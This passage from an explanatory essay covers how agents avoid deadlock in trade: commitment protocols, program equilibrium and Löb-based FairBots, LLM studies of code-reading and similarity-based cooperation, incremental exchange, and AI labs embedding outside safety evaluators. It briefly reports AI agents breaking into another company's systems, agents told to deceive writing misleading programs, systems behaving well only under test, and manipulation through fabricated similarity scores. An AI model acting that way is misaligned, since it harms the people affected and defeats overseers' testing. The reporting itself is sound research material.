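Wan and Singh leave each agent to decide when to yield. Yolum and Singh address that decision in the paper that supplied the $10 trade. They say that agents that make and keep commitments incautiously risk loss, while agents that are too cautious may deadlock. They adapt monotonic concession, a negotiation method in which the parties move towards each other a little at a time. Each agent starts with a weak promise and strengthens it as its partner does the same. If the partner stops, the agent can stop too, before it has risked much.

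They begin by comparing what each promise would cost the customer at the next step with what it might bring her.

| Customer's promise | Risk to her | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| To pay if the merchant delivers | She will owe the money | The goods |
| To pay if the merchant promises to deliver | She will owe the money | The merchant's promise |
| To pay, without conditions | She will have to pay | None |

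The first promise is best for her because she owes nothing until she has the goods. The merchant's table is the same with the last two columns swapped, so the promise that protects her best is the least attractive to him. The table covers only the next step, so it shows no benefit from the unconditional promise, even though that promise might persuade the merchant to make one in return.

Yolum and Singh then give six rules for making and strengthening promises. The agents take turns, and each rule is a move an agent may make in a particular situation.

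| Rule | Situation | Move |
|---|---|---|
| create-CC | The agent wants something from its partner | It promises its own part if the partner does the other |
| challenge | The partner has made a conditional promise | The agent makes the mirror-image promise |
| accept | The partner has made a conditional promise | The agent promises its part without conditions |
| complement | Both have made conditional promises | One agent drops its condition |
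| ponens | The partner has made an unconditional promise | The agent drops its own condition |
| discharge-C | Both have made unconditional promises | One agent does its part |

The pair "I pay if you ship" and "I ship if you pay" arises when one agent creates a conditional commitment (create-CC) and the other replies with challenge. Yolum and Singh point out that challenge is a rational reply for an honest agent that doubts its partner, and that two agents who doubt each other will deadlock at this pair. To move forward, one of them must use complement, but the rule does not determine which.

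Their numerical example shows how the values change. The customer values the goods at 2, an unconditional promise of them at 1 and a conditional promise at 0.5. Paying costs her 1, owing the money unconditionally costs 0.5, and owing it conditionally costs 0.25. The merchant's values are the same, with the goods and the payment swapped. One possible sequence follows.

| Move | Customer's value | Merchant's value | Total |
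|---|---|---|---|
| Customer promises to pay if he ships | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Merchant promises to ship if she pays | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Merchant drops his condition | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Customer drops hers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Merchant ships | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Customer pays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The agent making a move always loses half as much as the other gains, so the total rises with every move. Yolum and Singh conclude from this that the agents will reach a state where both have what they wanted. There are finitely many combinations of promises and deeds, and none can recur because the total always rises, so the process must end.

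The guarantee requires the completed trade to be worth more to each agent than no trade, and each move to give the recipient more value than the mover loses. Above all, every agent must make one of the six moves at every turn. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that repeats its last offer or says nothing, which is what agents do in a deadlock. Yolum and Singh acknowledge that it would in principle be irrational for an agent to lower its own valuation, but they suppose that an agent with some tolerance for risk will accept a small enough loss. That assumption is hard to apply to the last line of the example, where the customer already has the goods and paying reduces her value from 1.50 to 1.00.

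### When a promise is worth nothing

The total rises during the first four moves only because each agent puts some value on the other's promises. Yolum and Singh's general definition allows that value to be anything from zero to the full value of the deed, but their proof requires a promise to make its recipient strictly better off. The proof therefore does not cover an agent that has no faith in its partner and so values the partner's promises at zero.

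If both agents value each other's promises at zero and the other figures stay the same, the total falls to −0.25 after the first promise, then to −0.50, −0.75 and −1.00 after the next three. It turns positive only when the merchant ships. If the agents also feel no burden from their own promises, the total stays at zero throughout the four exchanges. They can make every promise in the proper order and be no closer to a trade, because one of them still has to act first with nothing to rely on.

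A positive value is not enough for a self-interested agent either. In the $10 trade, a customer who thinks the merchant is 85% likely to keep an unconditional promise of the goods should value that promise at 0.85 × $11, or $9.35. That satisfies the proof, but it is less than the $10 she would have to pay, so she should still refuse to go first. A longer series of promises also does not reduce the risk to whoever acts first.

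Promises help more if breaking them is expensive. Wan and Singh note that agents usually face a penalty for cancelling a commitment. A merchant who has taken the $10 saves $9 by keeping the goods, so if he were sure to face a penalty of more than $9, shipping would be cheaper. The customer could then value his promise at close to the full $11, even if she thought him dishonest. The penalty can come from a court or from losing future customers, provided that people can tell whether he kept the promise.

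### Anthropic, OpenAI and outside evaluators

Competing companies can face a similar problem over safety measures that slow them down or reveal their secrets, since each may prefer to act only if its rivals do. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps for slowing the development of the most capable AI systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. The second and third need coordination among companies and governments. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, while calling on governments to require it of other leading companies.

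In Wan and Singh's terms, this was an unconditional yield on one part of a larger bargain. It exposed Anthropic to unwelcome findings and the loss of trade secrets, risks its rivals would avoid if they did not follow. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, soon responded that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

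Both companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, partly out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, only the redaction of confidential information.

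By then, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an objection to this choice. A group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Anthropic would pay for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture.

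On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could publicly question. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators had less access and that some needed its approval to publish. In November Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work with embedded evaluators had begun.

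OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI is offering them some of the resources that its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. Each organisation has a defined task, and METR's is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

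These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Assessors have no access to the internal messaging system, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Anthropic has come closer with METR, but it too chooses its evaluators and decides what they may see.

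Anthropic's first move brought a matching promise, and some action followed, but it is uncertain how much of that action the move caused. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as well, a voluntary pledge that both companies had signed in late September. Amodei says rivals copy safety practices because recruits tell the companies they turn down which practice made them choose Anthropic. His explanation is plausible, but he is not a neutral source.

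The case also differs from the formal models because Wan and Singh treat a promised deed as either done or not done, whereas two companies can both claim to provide "employee-like access" while offering very different things. The day before Anthropic announced their arrangement, METR proposed more exact terms: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

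## Can agents that read each other's code avoid waiting for each other?

The conditional promises deadlocked because each trader was waiting for the other to act first. Suppose instead that each trader lets a program decide and lets the other side read its code. Each program may then be able to work out what the other will do, and base its choice on that, before any money or goods move.

Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form, program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the source code of the other player's program as input and then chooses an action, such as paying or keeping the money in the simultaneous version of the $10 trade. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

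The simplest cooperative program, often called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the customer and the merchant both submit it, they trade and gain $1 each. If the customer switches to a program that keeps her money, its code no longer matches the merchant's, so he keeps the goods and she gains nothing. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary players would both defect.

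If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, two honest traders have to submit identical text to cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a copy with one added comment. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the original defects against the copy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

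### Why two copiers never finish

A more flexible program would look at what its partner does instead of how it is written. The customer's program could run the merchant's program, see whether it ships, and pay if it does. But if the merchant's program works the same way, it will run the customer's program, which will run the merchant's again, and so on forever. This is a wait cycle inside a computer, because each run waits for the next to return a result and none ever does.

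A time limit ends the computation, but the programs still need a rule for what to do when time runs out. If the rule is to defect, both programs defect. If it is to cooperate, a cheat can submit a program that idles until the customer's simulation times out and then keeps the goods.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can be used to reason about software because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

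FairBot is safe as long as the axioms prove only true statements. A customer who uses it pays only if it proves that the merchant's program will ship, so the customer won't pay for goods that never ship. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P can also prove P itself. Even a reliable system can therefore prove that sentence only when it can prove P.

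Let A be the statement "the customer's program pays" and B the statement "the merchant's program ships". □A means "A is provable". The argument for two FairBots runs as follows.

1. The customer's program pays if it finds a proof of B, and the merchant's ships if it finds a proof of A. This follows from the code, so arithmetic proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
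3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Combining these steps, arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds its proof that the other cooperates, so the customer pays and the merchant ships.

Löb's theorem, which step 5 uses, has a short proof. It starts by constructing a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then P". By checking the proof of L, it can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove P.

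That reasoning also works inside the system, so the system proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if L is provable, then P", which is L itself. Having proved L, it can also prove that L is provable, and these two results together give P.

Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided the two sets have enough in common for the proof.

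A search through every possible proof might never end, so a usable FairBot needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) restate in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, where they also check the result by computer. Two FairBots that search all proofs of up to *k* symbols cooperate if *k* is large enough, but the theorem does not specify how large. Duclaux and colleagues describe a complete search as computationally impractical. Instead of running the searches, they proved theorems about what their programs would do.

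### A small chance of cooperating outright

Simulation can also work if the programs have a way to stop running each other. Caspar Oesterheld proposed such a program in 2019 and described it as ε-grounded Fair Bot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs its partner's program and copies the result.

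Suppose both traders use it. The customer's program usually runs the merchant's, which usually runs hers, and so on, but at each level the program has a chance *e* of cooperating without running the other. When that happens, every program above it copies the answer, and the customer pays. The merchant's chain ends in the same way, so he ships.

Let *N* be the expected number of programs in a chain, including the one that starts it. There is always one program, and with probability 1 − *e* it starts another chain of the same expected length. So

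*N* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*e*.

If the merchant always keeps the goods, the customer's program pays him with probability *e*, and she loses $10. Otherwise the program detects that he would keep the goods and does not pay, so her expected loss is 10*e* dollars. A smaller *e* reduces the expected loss but lengthens the computation.

Suppose some merchants use the grounded program and the rest always defect. The customer gains $1 from each merchant who uses the program and loses an average of $10*e* to each one who always defects, so she breaks even if the share of merchants using the program is 10*e*/(1 + 10*e*).

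| Chance *e* of cooperating outright | Expected programs in a chain | Expected loss to a certain defector | Cooperative share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50 cents | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 cents | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 cent | 1% |

A customer who pays first needs a merchant who is at least 91% reliable if she has no access to the merchant's code. If she has access and *e* is 1%, she can trade in a market where only one merchant in ten is honest, though she could still lose the full $10 on any one trade. FairBot removes this exposure but needs a proof, while the grounded program only needs to be able to run its partner's code.

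The value of *e* must also be low enough to deter cheating. A merchant who always keeps the goods receives the customer's $10 with probability *e*, so he expects 10*e* dollars, compared with $1 for trading honestly. The customer's *e* must therefore be no more than 1/10. The merchant's must be no more than 1/11, because a customer who keeps her money gets goods worth $11 whenever his program ships outright. In the game Oesterheld analyses, the limit is 2/3, because the gain from cheating is smaller there relative to the gain from cooperation.

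Only one of the two programs needs the random element, because the chain ends if either program stops. This is similar to the farmer's cycle, where one agent released the others by being willing to go first unconditionally. Here, one agent yields only rarely, and its partner cannot predict when.

### When different programs meet

Traders who choose their programs separately may choose different ones, but Oesterheld shows that FairBot and the grounded program still cooperate with each other. The grounded program cooperates whenever FairBot does, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the grounded program will. Löb's theorem then gives the required proof, much as it does for two FairBots.

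A program stricter than FairBot can defect against the grounded program. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. The grounded program fails a strict version of this test, because it cooperates with probability *e* even when its partner is certain to defect. If *e* is 5%, it defects against such a partner only 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires at least 99% will defect against it. A customer using the grounded program then loses 50 cents on average to a merchant using PrudentBot, who would have traded with a customer using FairBot.

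Limits on proof length create another difficulty for PrudentBot. To show that a FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search will fail. A proof that no proof of up to *k* symbols exists may itself need more than *k* symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, whether two PrudentBots with the same limit cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. If those proofs are too long, the extra check causes a stall, and both programs defect even though they would have cooperated if they could have finished checking each other.

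A reversed version of FairBot cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's. By Löb's theorem, the prediction that the programs try to prove is self-fulfilling, and that prediction is cooperation for two FairBots but defection for two of the reversed programs.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) left open what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image, the same program with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Duclaux and colleagues answer this for their own proof system. Swapping the two words throughout both programs turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. A merchant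 who used the generous-looking mirror image against a customer using FairBot would lose his $9 of goods.

Even specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines. Critch, Dennis and Russell described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect", and they expected it to cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every partner if the limit on its proof search is large enough. If the program found a proof of the conditional, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the conditional would be true. Because a proof would make the conditional true in this way, Löb's theorem implies that the program finds one.

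Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. Suppose three agents share a project, and each will contribute only if both others do. Each grounded program cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise runs two others, each of which may run two more. The expected number of runs is finite only if 2(1 − *e*) is less than 1, so *e* must be above one half. An agent with $10 at stake would then lose more than $5 on average to partners who always defect. If all programs at the same level drew the same random number, they would stop together, and the process would eventually end for any positive *e*. But the agents would need a source of random numbers that they all trusted. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine the conditions for such equilibria in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025).

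The farmer, the miller and the baker would avoid the branching, because each needs to simulate only its own supplier.

Reading each other's code also doesn't settle the terms of the trade. If the customer's program rejects any price above $9.50 and the merchant's rejects any below $10.50, they still won't trade. Transparency can make such demands more tempting, because the other side can see that they are genuine. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes programs that commit to replacing a failed negotiation with a better outcome if the partner's program does the same. Under certain assumptions, each side gets at least as much as in the efficient deal it likes least. This guarantee would prevent a ruinous war over territory, but it adds nothing in the $10 trade, because the customer's least favorable deal is a price of $11, which leaves her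 no better off than not trading.

### How much can real AI systems see of each other?

All these results require a program to read the code that will actually run. Companies rarely show outsiders the internal workings of their AI systems, and even a complete copy of a neural network would not come with proofs about its behaviour. The customer might instead test the merchant's system on sample orders, but a dishonest merchant could supply a system that ships the goods during tests and keeps them in the real trade.

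Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, code reading adds no new equilibrium outcomes in which each player submits a single program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the system being tested cannot distinguish them from real trades.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated partial transparency with eight programs. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with under full transparency. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that these probabilities removed.

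When programs required a 50% probability, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 14%, if the information came from the programs' behaviour. When they required 80%, full cooperation needed a transparency of 48%, and at 47% every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about pairings that logicians have not settled, but they show how more cautious agents can fail to cooperate with the same information that lets less cautious agents cooperate.

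Language models could make code reading more practical by predicting what a program will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies. This lets an agent assess more kinds of partners, but an agent that relies on such a prediction loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

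Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how accurately language models can judge from a program's code whether it will cooperate. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every meaningful name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

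An accuracy of 88% may be too low for the $10 trade. If 88% of the merchants that a model judged cooperative shipped, a customer who paid them would lose an average of 32 cents per trade. Newer models may be more accurate, but the test was easier than a real program game because the partner's behaviour was fixed, whereas a FairBot has to predict a program that is trying to predict it.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After every ten-round game, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs meant to mislead but did not score much better than their opponents.

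The programs examined the partner's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to their partners' code by rewriting their own programs between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules based on the partner's past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. Either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain payoff maximisers won in a coin-collecting game. So access to code did not reliably favour honest agents, even though every agent could read its partner's complete and accurate code.

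### Cooperating with a similar partner

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know that they are alike, for example because they run on the same language model. A customer's agent might then reason that if it pays, the merchant's agent will probably ship, because the two tend to make the same choice. Supporters of this reasoning treat an agent's own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Critics reply that paying does not cause the merchant's agent to ship, so the customer's agent would still do better by keeping the money.

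In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that they were playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a partner, and gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the partner was to them. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Given a similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and first reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

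Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a similarity score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little. Cooperation was much harder to obtain in a game with more than two players.

Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice as they did, and usually assumed the partner would otherwise defect. In the $10 trade, a customer reasoning this way would pay only if the score was above 10/11, the same 91% she required of a merchant when paying first. She might decide to trade because of the score, but she could still lose the full $10.

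It is also unclear what the scores measure. Kundu and colleagues told the models which test a score came from, but this made little difference to most models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored scores based on coin tosses or die rolls, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%.

Models also tended to overrate their similarity when they judged it themselves. Different models often gave different answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. When the researchers calculated similarity from those answers, the models almost always defected against each other. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and assigned their own similarity scores, they cooperated much more often. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate such agents with a fabricated similarity score.

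## Can the work be cut into steps small enough to be safe?

A customer who can neither read the merchant's code nor predict what he will do can still risk less at any one time by buying the goods in portions and paying for each one only after the previous one has arrived. If the merchant vanishes, she loses the price of one portion.

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, work out when such an exchange can run without a court to enforce it. Software agents may operate under different laws or none, and an agent can disappear when its owner shuts down the program. Sandholm and Lesser therefore look for a safe sequence, in which each party always gains more by finishing the exchange than by vanishing with what it already has, so even a dishonest agent will continue. Following the sequence is a subgame perfect equilibrium,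 so neither party could gain by departing from it at any stage.

### The $10 trade in ten portions

Suppose the goods divide evenly into ten portions. The customer pays $1 for each portion before it arrives, and each is worth $1.10 to her and $0.90 to the merchant. She never has more than $1 at risk, because she receives each portion before paying for the next. She has no reason to stop early, because she gains 10 cents from every portion.

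The merchant is tempted each time he receives a payment. Let *k* be the number of portions he has still to deliver, including the one she has just paid for. If he vanishes, he saves goods worth $0.90 but loses a profit of 10 cents on each of the *k* − 1 later portions. His net gain is

0.90 − 0.10(*k* − 1) = 1 − 0.1*k* dollars.

| Portions still to deliver | Saved by vanishing | Later profit lost | Net gain from vanishing |
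|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0 |
| 7 | $0.90 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $0.90 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| 1 | $0.90 | $0 | $0.90 |

If defecting would cost him $0.90, for example in business lost after a bad review, that is now enough to remove the temptation, compared with $9 for the undivided trade.

The customer also needs less confidence in him. She should start if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be reliable, compared with 91% for the undivided trade. The 50% threshold is the same as for a trial that could lead to ten whole trades.

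### The last portion

If the merchant can defect without penalty, the plan fails. Once he has the tenth payment, he has no later profit to lose, so he keeps the goods. A customer who foresees this will not make the tenth payment. The ninth portion then becomes the last, so he would keep that one too, and she should not pay for it either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier portion, so the customer never makes the first payment.

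Smaller portions alone do not remove the incentive to cheat on the last one. With a thousand portions, the last payment is one cent, and the merchant still gains nine-tenths of a cent by keeping the goods. If the customer paid after each delivery instead, she would be the one with an incentive to cheat at the end. With ten portions, she could keep the last one without paying and save $1.

The sequence therefore needs some penalty for defection, however small. Sandholm's *eMediator* describes a planning program that takes as input how much gain the buyer and the seller would each give up to protect their reputation, and uses these amounts to set how large the portions can be. *Unenforced E-commerce transactions* (Sandholm 1997) recommends dividing exchanges even when the parties cannot identify each other. But an anonymous merchant has little reputation to lose, so something else has to deter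 him from defecting at the end of the exchange, such as the loss of an account he wants to keep using.

Equal portions are also wasteful. Early in the trade the merchant has more future profit to lose, so the customer can safely pay for more at once. Let *d* be his cost of defection in dollars and *r* the share of the goods still to come. If she pays for a share *x*, he saves 9*x* dollars by vanishing and loses a profit of *r* − *x* dollars on the rest, because the whole trade earns him $1. He has no reason to vanish if

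9*x* − (*r* − *x*) ≤ *d*, that is, if *x* ≤ (*r* + *d*)/10.

When *d* is 10 cents, she can begin by paying $1.10, and her last payment is about 8 cents. Shrinking the portions this way takes far fewer steps than dividing the goods equally.

| Merchant's cost of defection | Equal portions needed | Shrinking portions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.90 | 10 | 8 |
| $0.50 | 18 | 11 |
| $0.10 | 90 | 23 |
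| $0.01 | 900 | 44 |

If *d* is zero, the customer can never pay for more than a tenth of what remains, so the trade never finishes.

The problem of the last portion disappears if nobody knows which portion is last. Suppose the customer buys the same goods regularly, and after each portion she orders another with probability *c*. The merchant then expects *c*/(1 − *c*) further orders, each earning him 10 cents. Once *c* reaches 90%, this expected profit is at least the 90 cents he would save by vanishing, which is reason enough to deliver.

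Portions of real goods may differ in how much they cost to supply and how useful they are. Sandholm's planner, eExchangeHouse, takes two graphs from the user, one showing how the buyer's benefit accumulates as the goods arrive and the other showing how the seller's costs do. It is designed to find a safe sequence with the fewest portions and to warn the user if no safe sequence exists.

The order of delivery matters when the goods differ. Suppose a merchant sells a $6 lamp and four $1 bulbs, each at a 10% profit. If he has to deliver the lamp last, he can save $5.40 by vanishing with the payment for it. If he has to deliver it first, vanishing still saves him $5.40, but he loses the 40 cents of profit he would have made on the bulbs. A computer can find a safe order quickly if the value of each item does not depend on which others have arrived. If it does, as with the parts of a machine,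 the search can take too long when there are many items.

### Starting with low stakes

Keeping the last portions of a trade small protects the customer from a merchant who has nothing left to gain. She can also begin a new relationship with small orders, which protect her from a merchant who never meant to be honest, unless he waits for a large order before cheating. Whether he waits depends on how fast she increases the size of her orders.

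Suppose the merchant makes a profit of 10% on each order, and there is a probability *c* that another order will follow, *g* times as large as the present one. If he cheats now, he keeps the whole payment. If he delivers now and cheats next time, he earns a tenth of the present payment and expects *cg* times as much from the next. Waiting pays him better if

0.1 + *cg* > 1, that is, if *cg* > 0.9.

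If there is an 80% chance that another order will follow, a dishonest seller will wait to cheat when each order is more than 12.5% larger than the last. A customer who jumps from $10 orders to a $100 order therefore gives him a strong reason to behave well until the $100 order. If her orders grow by 10% at a time, he does better by cheating on the first, when she has least to lose.

In 1999, the economist Joel Watson modelled partners who are unsure of each other's motives, so they start small and raise the stakes as they become more confident. In 2002, Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas analysed partners who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, as when each invests in equipment that only the other can use. Neither partner makes a large commitment that it could not take back, so both increase their cooperation a little at a time. When payoffs change smoothly with the level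 of cooperation, these increases shrink, and the partners never reach the level that would be best for both, however patient they are.

### Risking only earlier gains

A customer can limit her total loss while placing larger and larger orders. Suppose she is prepared to lose $1. She orders $1 of goods, receives goods worth $1.10, and risks $1.10 on the next order. If she keeps reinvesting all her gains, she can afford a $10 order after 25 deliveries. If the merchant then vanishes with her money, she has lost only $1 overall.

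Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, apply this idea to agents that learn by trial and reward. They start from the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself, whatever its partner does. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent receives 0.75 if both cooperate, 0.25 if both defect, 1 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. An agent that always defects is therefore sure of at least 0.25 per round. A strategy is ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below the guaranteed amount. Roman and colleagues call ε the agent's risk capital.

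A perfectly safe agent can never cooperate first in this game, since its partner might defect. An agent that wants to do well with partners who reward cooperation, on the other hand, has to cooperate. Roman and colleagues prove that some conflict between the two aims is unavoidable, and calculate how much an ε-safe agent must give up. Let *M* be the most that any strategy could earn with a partner who rewards cooperation, and *V* what the ε-safe strategy earns with that partner. Over *T* rounds,

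*M* − *V* ≥ (*I*/*T*)*M* − *d*ε(Φᴵ⁺¹ − 1)/(Φ − 1).

Here *I* is the number of rounds the agent needs to build up to full cooperation, and Φ limits how fast its cooperation can grow from one round to the next. The first term on the right is the loss if the agent earned nothing during the build-up, and the second is what its growing cooperation earns back in those rounds. The other quantities are

Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4*C*))/2, where *C* = *d*/(*P* − *S*), and

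*I* = −log ε/log Φ, rounded up, or *T* if that is smaller.

*P* is the payoff when both defect and *S* is the payoff of an agent that cooperates alone, so *P* − *S* is what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector. The theorem assumes that defection is safe, that mutual cooperation is best for the pair, and that the agent's expected payoff in any round exceeds the guaranteed amount by at most *d* times its probability of cooperating in the previous round.

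In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields 0.5 more than mutual defection, and a lone cooperator loses 0.25. With *d* at 0.5, *C* and Φ are both 2, so the probability of cooperating can at most double each round. The build-up takes seven rounds when ε is 0.01 and ten when ε is 0.001, so cutting the risk to a tenth adds only three rounds. In a long relationship these early rounds matter little, because the loss stops growing once the agent cooperates fully.

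Growth is fast only where cooperation earns a lot compared with what it risks, and the $10 trade is much less favorable. If both sides act at the same time, the customer gains $1 by cooperating and risks $10, so *C* is 0.1 and Φ is only 1.09. With an ε of 0.01, the build-up takes 53 rounds.

### When two cautious agents meet

Roman and colleagues then built an algorithm called ARCTIC. Before each round, the agent assumes its partner is an adversary with probability 1 − ε and someone who rewards cooperation with probability ε, and it chooses the best action under that assumption. Afterwards it adds to ε whatever it expected to earn above the guaranteed amount, or subtracts the shortfall, and caps ε at 1. The agent can therefore risk more when its partner cooperates, while exploitation reduces ε until the agent has nothing left to risk.

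They trained small neural networks to play this way and tested them over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and of a stag hunt. The table shows the average total score of an ARCTIC agent when it began with risk capital of 0 or 1. Two agents that always defected would score 25 each. Two that always cooperated would score 75 each in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 each in the stag hunt.

| Partner | Prisoner's dilemma, starting at 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, starting at 1 | Stag hunt, starting at 0 | Stag hunt, starting at 1 |
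|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ARCTIC agent | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| An agent trained to reward cooperation | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| An adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |

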